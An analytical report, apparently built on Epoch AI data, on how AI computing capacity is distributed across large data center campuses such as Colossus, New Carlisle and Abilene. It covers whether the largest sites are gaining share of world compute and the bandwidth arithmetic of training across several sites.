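Universities and government laboratories hold a smaller share. Pilz, Rahman and colleagues estimate in *GPU Clusters* (2025) that the private sector's share of AI computing capacity rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. The public share is probably below the remaining 20%, because public laboratories tend to announce their machines while companies such as Google disclose few of theirs.

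The remainder also includes sites in China of unknown size. Globaia's *The Build-out* notes that only 3 of the 86 sites in the September data were Chinese and attributes this to the limits of open sources. Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in China, but four Chinese sites in its database (Horinger, Wuhu, Zhangbei and Envision Galaxy Ulanqab) had only about 214,000 H100e in total this autumn, or 0.6% of the world's compute. Most Chinese AI compute must therefore be elsewhere, and some of it could be in large campuses. A campus with Horinger's mix of Huawei chips would need about 1.6 GW of IT power to match the compute at Fairwater Atlanta, so an undiscovered Chinese site is more likely to change the ranking by power than by compute.

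## How much of each developer's compute is in its largest site

At the end of 2025, the New Carlisle campus had about 40% of Anthropic's operating AI compute, though only 3 to 4% of the world's. SpaceXAI was more concentrated, with about 90% of its compute at its two sites in Memphis. OpenAI and Google DeepMind spread their compute more widely, and each probably had less than a quarter of it in its largest site.

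These shares combine two sets of Epoch AI estimates for the end of December 2025. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives the compute that each frontier developer used, and site data published in June 2026 gives the capacity of the campuses.

| Developer | Compute used (H100e) | 90% interval | Largest site | Compute at the site (H100e) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Colossus 1 and 2 together | 554,000 | 90% (79–100%) |
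| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | New Carlisle | 470,000 | 39% (27–56%) |
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Abilene | 250,000 | 14% (11–20%) |
| OpenAI, if it used all of Fairwater Atlanta | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Fairwater Atlanta | 370,000 | 21% (17–30%) |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | New Albany, Ohio | 210,000 | 13% (8–21%) |
| Meta | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Prometheus or Temple | 170,000–410,000 | 17–41% (10–68%) |

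The ranges in brackets include only the uncertainty in each developer's total, except Meta's, which also includes the uncertainty in its largest site. The estimates for the other developers' largest sites have errors too, typically up to a factor of 1.4. If the errors in the totals and the site estimates are independent, the 80% range for the share of Anthropic's compute at New Carlisle is about 26% to 61%.

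### How much compute each developer uses

The totals count the chips each developer can use, whoever owns them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, while Google's AI lab can use only part of what Google owns, as Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains.

OpenAI's total is the best documented of the larger ones, because the company has published its capacity: 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) treats these figures as IT power, with a 10% chance that they are facility power, and assumes that OpenAI's chips match the mix that Nvidia was selling. This gives 1.74 million H100e. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending and typical rental prices gives 1.64 million. Both estimates probably exclude the chips on which Microsoft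 runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, which could add up to 25%. Adding the full 25% would lower Abilene's share from 14% to about 11%.

The estimate for Anthropic rests on a weaker source, a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 GW. Epoch AI allows for possible bias and multiplies a median of 1,377 MW by 865 H100e per megawatt. That rate is an average of 754 for Trainium2, the Amazon chip at New Carlisle, and 977 for Anthropic's Nvidia and Google chips. The exact mix has little effect on New Carlisle's share, which would be 36% if Trainium2 used 20% of the power rather than about half, and 42% if it used 80%.

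Anthropic's spending suggests a smaller total. It reportedly paid $6.8 billion for cloud compute in 2025, 42% of what OpenAI paid. If its compute had also been 42% of OpenAI's, it would have had about 730,000 H100e, and New Carlisle would have held 64% of them. But annual spending is a poor guide to December capacity if most of the growth came late in the year, and Amazon's and Google's chips may have cost Anthropic less than Nvidia's. The true share is therefore more likely to be near 40% than 64%.

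For DeepMind, Epoch AI starts from the 3.42 million H100e that Google had in operation. Google's finance chief said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute served its cloud business. Epoch AI then assumes that DeepMind and its models used 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half:

DeepMind's fraction = 0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57 = 0.46

Multiplying this by Google's operating total gives 1.58 million H100e. The interval is wide because, as Epoch AI acknowledges, the two percentages involve significant guesswork.

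Meta Superintelligence Labs shares Meta's chips with the recommender systems that choose posts and ads for Facebook and Instagram. Epoch AI assumes the lab had about half of Meta's 1.72 million operating H100e, plus some rented capacity.

SpaceXAI is the only developer whose total Epoch AI estimates by adding up individual sites. The two Memphis sites had 554,000 H100e, and Epoch AI adds about 61,000 for smaller sites and rented chips. Memphis would have had 82 to 95% of the company's compute if those additions were between 30,000 and 122,000. In its documentation, Epoch AI gives a slightly higher total of 635,000 and estimates a one-in-three chance that some of the next cluster at Colossus 2, also in Memphis, was already running.

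Together the five developers used about 6.1 million H100e. That is 38% of the world's operating compute if chips take one quarter to install, and 51% if they take two. The 51% figure is too high, because a longer delay would also lower the estimates for Google and Meta, which Epoch AI derives from their chip purchases. Epoch AI concludes that the five probably used less than half of the world total. Recommender systems, smaller developers and models for images, biology and robotics used much of the rest.

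### The largest sites in December 2025

Epoch AI counts Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 as separate sites. Each had about 277,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, so SpaceXAI's largest site held 45% of its compute. Together the two sites held 90%, which is a more useful figure for judging how exposed the company was to a storm or a legal dispute in Memphis.

Anthropic's other large Amazon site, in Madison County, Mississippi, had about 210,000 H100e. If Anthropic used all of it, that site and New Carlisle together held 57% of its compute. Epoch AI presumes that Anthropic is the sole or main user of New Carlisle, but is less sure about the Mississippi site.

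Which site was OpenAI's largest depends on how it and Microsoft divided Fairwater Atlanta. Abilene had only two of its eight buildings running, so Atlanta would have been OpenAI's largest site if OpenAI used more than about two-thirds of it. The two companies also shared a site in Goodyear, Arizona, with 210,000 H100e, and Epoch AI lists OpenAI as the only user of another Microsoft site, Project Osmium, with 150,000 H100e. Abilene and Osmium together had 23% of OpenAI's compute. Adding all of Atlanta and Goodyear would raise this to 56%, leaving over 700,000 H100e at other sites.

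Meta's share is the hardest to determine because Prometheus was growing so quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the campus had 92,000 H100e on October 14, 2025, and 410,000 on January 18, 2026, or 9% and 41% of the lab's December total. A straight line between the two dates gives about 350,000 on December 31, but capacity arrives one building at a time, so the actual figure could have been close to either estimate. Meta's largest site had at least 17% of the lab's total even if Prometheus had not grown since October, because Meta's site in Temple, Texas, had about 170,000 H100e on December 9. These percentages assume that the lab used every chip at each site, and would be lower if recommender systems ran on some of them.

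### How Google's sites in Ohio change the answer

Google had a 140,000 H100e site in Columbus and an 87,000 H100e site in Lancaster, both in the same part of Ohio as New Albany. Counted as one campus, the three sites total 437,000 H100e, or 28% of DeepMind's compute (range 17 to 43%), compared with 13% for New Albany alone.

Google also had three sites close together around Omaha, with 65,000 H100e in the city, 80,000 in the suburb of Papillion and 92,000 across the river in Council Bluffs, Iowa. Together they had 237,000, more than New Albany.

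Epoch AI listed 11 Google sites as operating at the end of 2025. The effective number of sites was 8.2, or 3.9 counting the three Ohio sites as one. The 11 sites together had 938,000 H100e, about 27% of Google's operating compute, so neither effective number describes the whole company.

The 13% figure also assumes that DeepMind used every chip at New Albany, which may overstate its concentration because Google also rents out chips and runs recommender systems. If DeepMind used 46% of the chips at each Ohio site, as it did across Google as a whole, New Albany would have held about 6% of its compute and the three Ohio sites together 13% rather than 28%. A power failure at all three would therefore affect 13 to 28% of DeepMind's compute, and a fire at New Albany alone would affect 6 to 13%.

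### Colossus

SpaceXAI, then called xAI, trained its Grok 2 model in 2024 on 20,000 H100s rented from Oracle. That year it spent about $6 billion on its own site, Colossus 1, in Memphis. Epoch AI's data show about 25,000 H100 equivalents there on August 11, 2024 and 100,000 on September 2, which made it the largest AI site Epoch AI had identified. Another 100,000 chips were running by February 2025. By that summer the site had 200,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H200, and 30,000 of its newer Blackwell chips, but New Carlisle had overtaken it.

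Colossus 2 had its first 110,000 Blackwell chips running by October 2025 and another 110,000 by April 2026. Gaffney reports in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* that dozens of temporary gas turbines power the company's expansion, amid fights over permits and pollution.

In May 2026, SpaceXAI gave up a third of its compute in Memphis when SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic. A second cluster of about the same size had opened at Colossus 2 a month earlier, so SpaceXAI still had roughly as much compute in Memphis as at the end of 2025, minus whatever part of Colossus 2 Anthropic also took.

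Accounts differ on why SpaceX gave up the site. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, relays a Bloomberg report that the company had problems with latency (delays in passing data) and mismatched chips when it connected Colossus 1 to its other data centers. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* attributes the decision to the mix of chips inside the building. The mix alone is a weak explanation, because about 87% of the chips were from one generation and SpaceXAI could have left the others out of a training run. Trouble linking the sites is a more plausible technical reason, since a run on the newest chips at Colossus 2 would have gained little from a slow connection to older ones.

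The companies also had commercial motives. SpaceX was preparing to sell shares to the public, and The Decoder suggests that Grok alone could not justify the cost of Colossus 1. Anthropic needed capacity immediately. *SpaceX to give Anthropic access to Colossus AI data center* (Çakmak, 2026) reports that Anthropic planned to use the site to raise its subscribers' usage limits.

The rental soon extended beyond Colossus 1. According to SpaceX's S-1 filing, quoted in Willison (2026), it covers capacity at both Memphis sites and costs $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, after lower initial payments in May and June. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) notes that either party can end the agreement with 90 days' notice. The users of these chips could therefore change again within a few months.

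Epoch AI does not estimate how much of Colossus 2 Anthropic rents, but Google's contract with SpaceX allows a rough guess. Google agreed to pay $920 million a month, beginning in October 2026, for 110,000 chips, which Epoch AI presumes are Blackwells totaling about 280,000 H100e. At the same price per H100e, Anthropic's payment would rent about 380,000 H100e, about 100,000 more than Colossus 1 has. A smaller customer, the startup Reflection AI, pays $150 million a month, enough for about 46,000 H100e at that price.

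On these assumptions, outside customers had about 700,000 of the 1.75 million H100e at the two sites on November 30, 2026, or 40%. Their share could be higher, because older chips usually rent for less. Anthropic has signed further agreements with SpaceX since May. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* values the whole series at up to $120.5 billion through 2029, compared with $45 billion for the original deal. SpaceXAI and its competitors Anthropic and Google now all have contracts for chips in Memphis.

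### Abilene

Developers first planned the Abilene site as a cryptocurrency mine, according to an Associated Press report on WTOP. They redesigned it after ChatGPT set off the AI boom, and in January 2025 President Trump announced it as part of Stargate, a national building programme for OpenAI. The first of the eight buildings was running by late September 2025 and the second by Christmas. Two more followed by late May 2026, and all eight were probably open by November 1.

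Cold weather in the campus's first winter disrupted the liquid-cooling equipment and took several buildings offline for several days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed*. Only two buildings were in service in early March, so either "several" means those two or the outage also affected buildings that Crusoe was still fitting out.

Oracle and OpenAI had been negotiating to lease another 600 MW next to the campus, which would have brought it close to 2 GW. Bloomberg reported on March 6, 2026 that they had dropped the plan because of drawn-out financing talks and a change in OpenAI's needs. Many of the outlets and social media accounts that repeated the story shortened it to "canceled", which made it sound as if the whole campus were in doubt.

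Oracle replied on March 9 that the reports were "false and incorrect". It said that two buildings were fully operational, that the rest of the campus was on schedule, and that it had finished leasing another 4.5 GW for OpenAI. The reply did not address the 600 MW expansion. Tom's Hardware's *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports* (2026) quotes a clarification that Ed Ludlow, one of the Bloomberg reporters, posted soon afterwards. He wrote that Oracle and OpenAI were not going ahead with the expansion lease, but that their separate agreement for 4.5 GW at several American sites remained on track.

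Sachin Katti, OpenAI's head of compute infrastructure, said the company had considered a larger campus but "ultimately chose to put that additional capacity in other locations". Bloomberg's original report about the expansion was therefore correct, although the existing campus was still going ahead, as Oracle had said. A screenshot of a LinkedIn post by a supposed insider also seemed to support the cancellation story, but it was fake.

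The most convincing explanation for OpenAI's choice is timing. The Information reported that the extra site would not have power for about a year. Nvidia expected to be selling Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, by then, so OpenAI risked opening a new site with outdated chips. This explanation fits Epoch AI's June 2026 projection, which expected the first compute on the adjoining land only in September 2027. Financing may have mattered too, because Oracle reportedly had more than $100 billion of debt.

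Crusoe then needed another tenant. Nvidia reportedly paid it a $150 million deposit to hold the space and approached Meta, to keep out chips from its rival AMD. But Microsoft, which owns about 27% of OpenAI and was once its only cloud provider, took over the project later in March. Crusoe is constructing two buildings for Microsoft, along with a power plant. With OpenAI's eight buildings, they would bring the complex to ten buildings and 2.1 GW.

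Epoch AI projected in June that Microsoft's part, which is on land OpenAI declined, will have 1.5 million H100e by November 2027. That would be 50% more than OpenAI has at its flagship campus next door.

In June, Epoch AI listed seven other OpenAI Stargate sites, in Ohio, Michigan, Wisconsin, New Mexico, two Texas counties and the United Arab Emirates, but none had any operating compute. It expected the Emirati site to start operating first, in December 2026. OpenAI had decided to spread its future capacity across several sites, but most of its new Stargate compute was still going into Abilene.

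### Shares in late 2026

The newest estimates of developers' total compute are for December 2025. As of late November 2026, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* listed its user data as last updated on September 9. Anthropic's S-1 filing does not provide a newer estimate, because it gives neither gigawatts nor a breakdown by chip type, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

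In May, Epoch AI cited third-party forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026. New Carlisle's 1,037 MW would be roughly 17 to 21% of Anthropic's power capacity, down from about 44% a year earlier, even though the campus had grown by about 70%. Abilene's 824 MW would be roughly 14 to 16% of OpenAI's, up from 11% when two buildings were running.

An estimate based on spending gives a similar result for Anthropic. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's compute spending is rising fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than in all of 2025. If Anthropic's compute also quadrupled during 2026, New Carlisle would hold about 17% of the total. For OpenAI, whose spending is rising threefold a year, the same method puts 19% at Abilene. If chips became cheaper, compute would grow faster than spending, and both shares would be somewhat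 lower.

For Google and Meta, only a cruder check is possible, which assumes that each lab's compute grew 2.6-fold, in line with the world's. Epoch AI listed 18,000 H100e in Pryor, Oklahoma, at the end of 2025, and by late November 2026 Google had a site there with 637,000. That would be about 15% of DeepMind's total if DeepMind used all of it, close to the share that New Albany, which is in a different state, had a year earlier. Prometheus, with 770,000 H100e, would have about 30% of the Meta lab's compute.

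Anthropic is likely to spread its compute out further. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that the company also plans to set up its own data centers, under a plan called Anthropic Direct. Other firms would provide the buildings and power and run the sites day to day, and Anthropic would lease the computing capacity. UA.News reports that the aim is to depend less on suppliers that also compete with Anthropic. The company already has software that divides work among Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips, which makes it easier to use sites with different hardware. More suppliers would reduce its dependence on any one campus, but the new sites could still be very large.

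## Whether the largest sites are gaining share

The largest site's estimated share of world AI compute has risen from about 3% in 2024 to about 4% in late 2026, but the estimates are uncertain enough that the true share may not have risen. Campuses have repeatedly set new size records, but the world's stock of chips has grown almost as fast.

### How two growth rates determine the share

The largest site's share is its compute, L, divided by the world total, W. If L doubles every a months and W doubles every b months, a year multiplies the share by:

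2^(12/a) ÷ 2^(12/b) = 2^(12/a − 12/b)

The largest campus's share of world AI compute rises only if the capacity of the largest campus at any given time doubles faster than the world total. If that capacity doubles every seven months and the world total doubles every six, the share falls.

Epoch AI finds that the record for compute at a single site doubles every seven months, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. It finds the same growth rate for total world compute since 2022, with a 90% confidence interval of six to eight months for the doubling time. If both double every seven months, the largest site's share of the total stays flat. If the world total doubles every six months, the share falls by 18% a year, and if it doubles every eight months, the share rises by 16% a year. These changes are relative to the share itself, so a 4% share would move by less than one percentage point in a year.

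The trend for single sites is less certain than the trend for the world because it is based on only about ten records. To test it, Epoch AI randomly varied the sizes and opening dates of the sites 1,000 times and refitted the trend each time. The middle 90% of the results ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold growth a year. With the world total growing 3.3-fold a year, the largest sites' share could be changing by anything from a 30% annual fall to a 55% annual rise.

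The two trends also cover different periods. The world figure includes 2023, when ChatGPT's success set off a rush for Nvidia's H100 and quarterly additions of compute grew at a rate of about sixfold a year. Since 2024, according to Epoch AI, additions have grown only about 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months. With a nine-month doubling time, the formula gives a share that rises by 30% a year.

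That overstates the rise so far, because share depends on the total stock of compute rather than on new additions. When sales growth slows, the stock keeps growing faster than sales for a while because it started from a small base. Epoch AI's quarterly sales records add up to a stock of 1.6 million H100e at the end of 2023 and 6.9 million a year later, a 4.4-fold increase. The stock then roughly tripled in 2025, and a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives 2.6-fold growth over a year. Growth in the world's stock has therefore slowed towards the threshold at which the largest site would gain share, but it was above that threshold when the records began.

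Growth in world AI compute could also pick up again. Epoch AI finds no statistically significant slowdown within the period since 2024 and suggests that weaker recent growth may reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips. Google's supplier Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, double the previous quarter's total, according to Epoch AI. All chipmakers sold about 3.9 million H100e in the same quarter of 2025.

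### The record-holders and their shares

Measuring the largest site's share of world compute is a more direct test than comparing growth rates. The table lists the largest site each time the record changed and gives its share of the compute in operation worldwide, counting every chip sold at least three months earlier as in operation.

| Date | Largest site | Compute (H100e) | World total (H100e) | Share |
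|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google Papillion | 80,000 | 3.0 million | 2.7% |
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 | 3.3 million | 3.1% |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 | 6.0 million | 3.4% |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | 300,000 | 9.4 million | 3.2% |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta | 370,000 | 13.2 million | 2.8% |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 | 16.2 million | 2.9% |
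| February 2026 | Prometheus | 490,000 | 18.9 million | 2.6% |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 690,000 | 19.9 million | 3.5% |
| May 2026 | Prometheus | 760,000 | 24 million | 3.2% |
| July 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,110,000 | 26 million | 4.3% |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | 36–40 million | 3.7–4.1% |

The site figures up to May 2026 come from Epoch AI, and the world totals up to March 2026 come from its chip sales data. For November 2026, the lower world total is based on the site database's coverage and the higher one on 2.6-fold growth in chip sales. The world totals for May and July are interpolations.

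From September 2024 to November 2026, the largest site grew almost 15-fold and the world total grew 11- or 12-fold, so the largest site's share of the total rose by roughly 10% a year. That increase is well within the uncertainty of the growth rates.

Much of the rise depends on a recent estimate of 1,246 MW for Colossus 2's IT power in November. If the figure were still 946 MW, the site's share would be about 3%, the same as Colossus 1's in September 2024. But the higher figure fits the trend. Extending the line that Epoch AI fitted to the earlier records gives 1.46 million H100e at the end of November 2026, almost exactly the current estimate.

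The table shows the share only at its high points. A site's compute jumps when a building opens and then stays level while the rest of the world adds chips, so its share rises suddenly and then falls. Colossus 1 had 1.7% of the world's compute just before it doubled in size in February 2025. Comparing a low point with a high point can show concentration doubling within a few months.

Five companies held the record for the most compute at one site in two years: Google, SpaceXAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Colossus 1 held it for nearly ten months, but no later site up to May 2026 held it for more than four. Some of these changes may have happened in a different order, because the gap between sites can be smaller than the error in the estimates. Prometheus passed New Carlisle in February 2026 by only about 4%, and Epoch AI expects 80% of its estimates for record sites to be within a factor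 of 1.3 for compute and within three months for dates.

The combined share of the five largest sites is a steadier measure. It was about 7% of the world's compute at the end of 2024, 10% in mid-2025, 10 to 11% at the end of 2025, 10% in March 2026 and 12 to 13.5% by late November 2026. The database covers older sites poorly, so the 2024 figure is probably too low and the rise before mid-2025 may not be real. The rise during 2026 is better supported, although Colossus 2 also accounts for part of it.

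The choice of world total affects the size of these shares more than how they compare across years. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put cumulative sales at more than 15 million H100e. With that total, New Carlisle's share at the end of 2025 would be 3% and the top five's 11%. With the later estimate of 20 million sold, the shares would be 2.3% and about 8%, but applying the same definition to every year would lower the other years' shares too.

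A longer comparison also shows little change. Pilz and colleagues found that the computing power of leading systems doubled every nine months between 2019 and 2025, which is about 2.5-fold growth a year. Over a similar period, the total computing power of Nvidia's chips grew about 2.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. At those rates, the leading system's computing power would have risen by about 10% a year relative to Nvidia's total. This is only a rough guide because it leaves out Google's and Amazon's chips.

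### Why the tracked share has tripled

The share of world compute in Epoch AI's site database has risen much faster, from about 15% in November 2025 to 26% at the end of March 2026, 44% in September and 46% in early December. This rise does not show that compute is becoming more concentrated, because the database also grew from 13 sites to 99 over the same period.

Most of this increase came from researchers adding sites to the database. Epoch AI's June 2026 data list 27 sites operating on November 4, 2025, with about 3.1 million H100e in total. The database showed only 2.5 million at the time, but most of the other 600,000 were already running.

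Comparing the largest site, or the five largest, at each date is better than following a fixed list of sites. Epoch AI mainly selects campuses that are new or under construction, and these will grow faster than old data centers even if compute is not becoming more concentrated. Epoch AI searched for the biggest sites first and thinks few larger ones are missing, though it says it may have missed one outside the United States.

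### Why the power record grows more slowly

Epoch AI finds that the single-site power record doubles every ten months. That is 2.3-fold growth a year, compared with 3.3-fold for compute, which implies that compute per megawatt at the largest sites rose by about 40% a year.

Newer chips explain most of this. Epoch AI's chip data list 700 watts for an H100 and 1,200 watts for a B200, which does 2.5 times as many operations. The B200 therefore needs about 475 watts per H100e, a third less than the H100. Google's TPUv7 needs about 410 watts per H100e. Amazon's Trainium2 needs about 740, so New Carlisle, which uses Trainium2, gained little from the improvement in efficiency.

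However, an improvement of 40% a year would double compute per megawatt in about two years, and the actual improvement seems to have been smaller. Colossus 2 has about 1.7 times as much compute per megawatt as the older H100 installation at Microsoft's SAT14. The fitted growth rates probably exaggerate the gap between compute and power growth, since each rate depends on a handful of records and the site with the most power may not have the most compute.

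Slower growth in power does not mean the largest sites are losing share by power, because better chips also reduce the world's electricity needs. Summing the power ratings in Epoch AI's sales data gives 4.1 GW of AI chips by September 2024 and 10.9 GW a year later, a 2.7-fold increase, while compute grew 3.3-fold. These totals cover only the chips, and Epoch AI estimates the data centers around them need roughly twice as much. On that basis, New Carlisle had about 3.3% of the world's AI power capacity at the end of 2025, close to the 3.7% that Colossus 2 had eleven months later.

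Campus power is nonetheless growing faster than it used to. The largest AI supercomputer in January 2019 was Summit, a 13 MW US government machine. By 2025, Epoch AI listed Colossus 1 at 280 MW, a doubling about every year and a half.

### Which projects slipped and which grew

In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast that five campuses would each reach a gigawatt of facility power during 2026. Epoch AI's later estimates, with its usual allowances for cooling and other overhead, suggest that all five missed the forecast dates.

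| Site | Forecast date for 1 GW | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | Reached around March 2026 |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | Reached around June 2026 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026, borderline | About 0.76 GW in November 2026 |
| Prometheus | May 2026 | About 0.81 GW in November 2026 |
| Abilene | July 2026 | Reached by November 2026 |

Some of these misses may be corrections to the estimates rather than construction delays. The original forecast for Fairwater Atlanta barely reached a gigawatt, and a small change in the assumed overhead would have put it below that.

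Shorter-term forecasts have also been too optimistic. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that Prometheus would have 1 million H100e by October 1, but it had 770,000 at the end of November. Epoch AI also projected that a campus the developer QTS is building in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, would have 990,000 H100e on November 15. Two weeks after that date, the site was not among the five largest, so it must have opened late or with less capacity than expected.

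Other campuses grew beyond the projections. In May 2026, Google's site in Pryor, Oklahoma, had an estimated 310,000 H100e, with no further growth listed. By late November, the estimate was 637,000. Colossus 2 passed the 1.1 million H100e that Epoch AI had projected for July. In late 2026 it is close to the 1.4 million that Epoch AI had forecast a year earlier, even though it reached a gigawatt several months late.

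OpenAI's Abilene campus grew less than its early plans suggested. Epoch AI's 2025 dataset included a third phase that would bring the campus to 2.2 GW in 2027. The complex may still approach that size, but only if Microsoft's buildings next door are counted. The same dataset included a very rough plan for Microsoft's Wisconsin campus to reach 1.5 GW by 2026. The first building there opened in April 2026 with about a quarter of that capacity.

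### Planned campuses to 2028 and 2030

Epoch AI ranked the largest planned campuses by their final IT power in November 2026:

| Site | Planned IT power (MW) | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|
| Fairwater Wisconsin | 2,263 | 2028 |
| New Carlisle | 1,925 | 2028 |
| Stargate New Mexico | 1,750 | 2028 |
| Hyperion, Louisiana | 1,632 | 2028 |
| Colossus 2 | 1,531 | 2027 |

Together they would have 9.1 GW, about twice the IT power of the five largest sites in late November 2026. If the world's AI power capacity more than doubles before they are finished, the top five will lose share unless other campuses, including some not yet under construction, overtake them.

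The ranking by compute may differ, because later campuses will get newer chips. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected 2 million H100e at Google's Goodnight campus in October 2027, 3.5 million at Cedar Rapids in November 2027 and 3.7 million at Hyperion in January 2028. It expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027.

The largest site's share would then fall before recovering. If the world total keeps growing 2.6-fold a year from 36 million H100e, it will reach about 80 million by October 2027. Colossus 2 would have about 2% of that, even after its planned expansion. Hyperion's 3.7 million would be 3.7% of the world total in January 2028, slightly below Colossus 2's current share. That capacity would also be about 30% below the trend for single-site records, and any delay would lower Hyperion's share.

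Pilz and colleagues extrapolated that the leading AI supercomputer would need 9 GW in 2030, the same figure as doubling the 280 MW of Colossus 1 every year for five years. The largest campus is ahead of that path so far. Annual doubling would give about 0.9 GW in November 2026, whereas Colossus 2 had an estimated 1.5 to 1.7 GW including cooling. It would give about 2.5 GW in the second quarter of 2028, when Fairwater Wisconsin should have 2.7 to 3.2 GW of facility power. The plans are therefore consistent with the extrapolation up to 2028, but far below the more recent trend, in which the power record doubles every ten months. If that trend continued, the largest site would have over 4 GW of IT power by the second quarter of 2028.

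None of the five largest planned campuses comes close to 9 GW. Epoch AI's 2025 dataset includes a campus in Abu Dhabi that its backers want to expand to 5 GW by about 2030, and an unconfirmed report of a Meta campus of similar size. Companies could still start building a 9 GW site in time, since the campuses in the dataset took between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to their first gigawatt, including forecast dates.

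Even a 9 GW campus would not necessarily have a larger share of the world's AI capacity than the 3.7% that Colossus 2 had in November 2026. With normal overhead, 9 GW of facility power is about 7 GW of IT power, which would also be 3.7% of the total if world capacity grew from 34 GW to about 190 GW. Capacity would need to grow by 60 to 70% a year to reach that level by 2030. If it grew more slowly, a 9 GW campus would make AI compute more concentrated than it is now.

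## Training in one site and across several

A company that wants 10 GW for a single training run can spread it across several sites. Nvidia has split training between data centers 1,000 km apart with little loss of speed. Newer methods work over much slower links, but the published tests used far smaller models than the leading ones. Distance matters because chips training the same model have to keep exchanging results, and its effect depends on what they exchange and how often.

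### Why the chips have to communicate

Training repeats one step many times. The model processes a batch of text, and the chips use its errors to calculate a gradient, a list of numbers that indicates how to change each weight to reduce those errors. A procedure called an optimizer then uses the gradient to update the weights.

The simplest way to use many chips is data parallelism. Each group of chips has its own copy of the model and processes a different part of the batch. The groups then average their gradients and all make the same update, which keeps the copies identical. No group can finish its update until it has the average, so the slowest group holds up the others.

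A large model also has to be split across chips because it doesn't fit on one. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill 25 chips. Gradients and optimizer state need more memory still. Engineers can divide the work in several ways, but Nvidia considers only two of them suitable between data centers.

| Method | How it divides the work | Suitable between sites |
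|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | Each group of chips has a whole model and part of the batch | Yes |
| Pipeline parallelism | Each group has some of the model's layers | Yes |
| Tensor parallelism | Each chip does part of the arithmetic within a layer | No |
| Expert parallelism | Each chip has some of the model's specialised sub-networks | No |
| Context parallelism | Each chip handles part of a long text | No |

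The last three methods need frequent exchanges over very fast connections. If tensor parallelism required four exchanges in each of 100 layers, with a delay of 10 milliseconds per exchange between two cities, the chips would spend four seconds waiting every time a piece of the batch passed through the model. These exchanges therefore have to stay within a rack or a building. With data parallelism, the sites need to synchronise only once per step.

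### How long two sites take to synchronise

The standard procedure for combining gradients is called all-reduce. With N sites, each site divides its gradient into N pieces. The sites first pass pieces around and add them up until each site has the total for one piece. They then pass the totals around until every site has all of them. In each of these two phases, a site sends N − 1 pieces, and each piece is 1/N of the gradient. The time needed is therefore:

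time = 2(N − 1)/N × parameters × bytes per parameter ÷ bandwidth

Bandwidth is the rate at which each site can send data while receiving at the same rate. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) use this formula as a lower limit and add the network's latency, the delay before data starts to arrive.

For example, two sites might train a model with one trillion parameters, using two bytes per gradient value and a link of 10 terabits per second (Tbit/s). With N = 2, the first factor is 1, so each site sends two terabytes, or 16 terabits, which takes 1.6 seconds. With many sites, the factor approaches 2 and the time approaches 3.2 seconds. The number of sites therefore affects the time less than the size of the model and the speed of the links do.

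For comparison, Charles and colleagues estimate that one training step takes 20 seconds for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, and 26 seconds for the largest version of Meta's Llama 3, which has 405 billion. If the chips were idle during the 1.6-second exchange, a 20-second step would take 8% longer and a five-second step 32% longer. Over a 1 Tbit/s link, the exchange would take 16 seconds and nearly double the length of the 20-second step.

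Sites can exchange much of the gradient while their chips are still computing, which greatly reduces the bandwidth they need. The gradient for the model's last layers is ready first, so a site can send it while computing the gradients for earlier layers. Without any overlap, two sites training the Llama model would need about 4.7 Tbit/s to keep their chips computing 95% of the time. A simulation by Charles and colleagues gives 0.32 Tbit/s for the same target, presumably because it allows for overlap.

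The formula treats each site as a single unit, however many chips it has. That works because the chips at a site can add up their gradients locally, so only one combined gradient has to cross the long link.

### Latency and the largest useful batch

A signal in optical fibre takes about five microseconds per kilometre, or five milliseconds over 1,000 km, which is small compared with the 1.6 seconds needed to send the gradient. For data parallelism between cities, bandwidth is usually the tighter limit. A company can buy more bandwidth, but it can't remove the delay due to distance by spending more on ordinary fibre.

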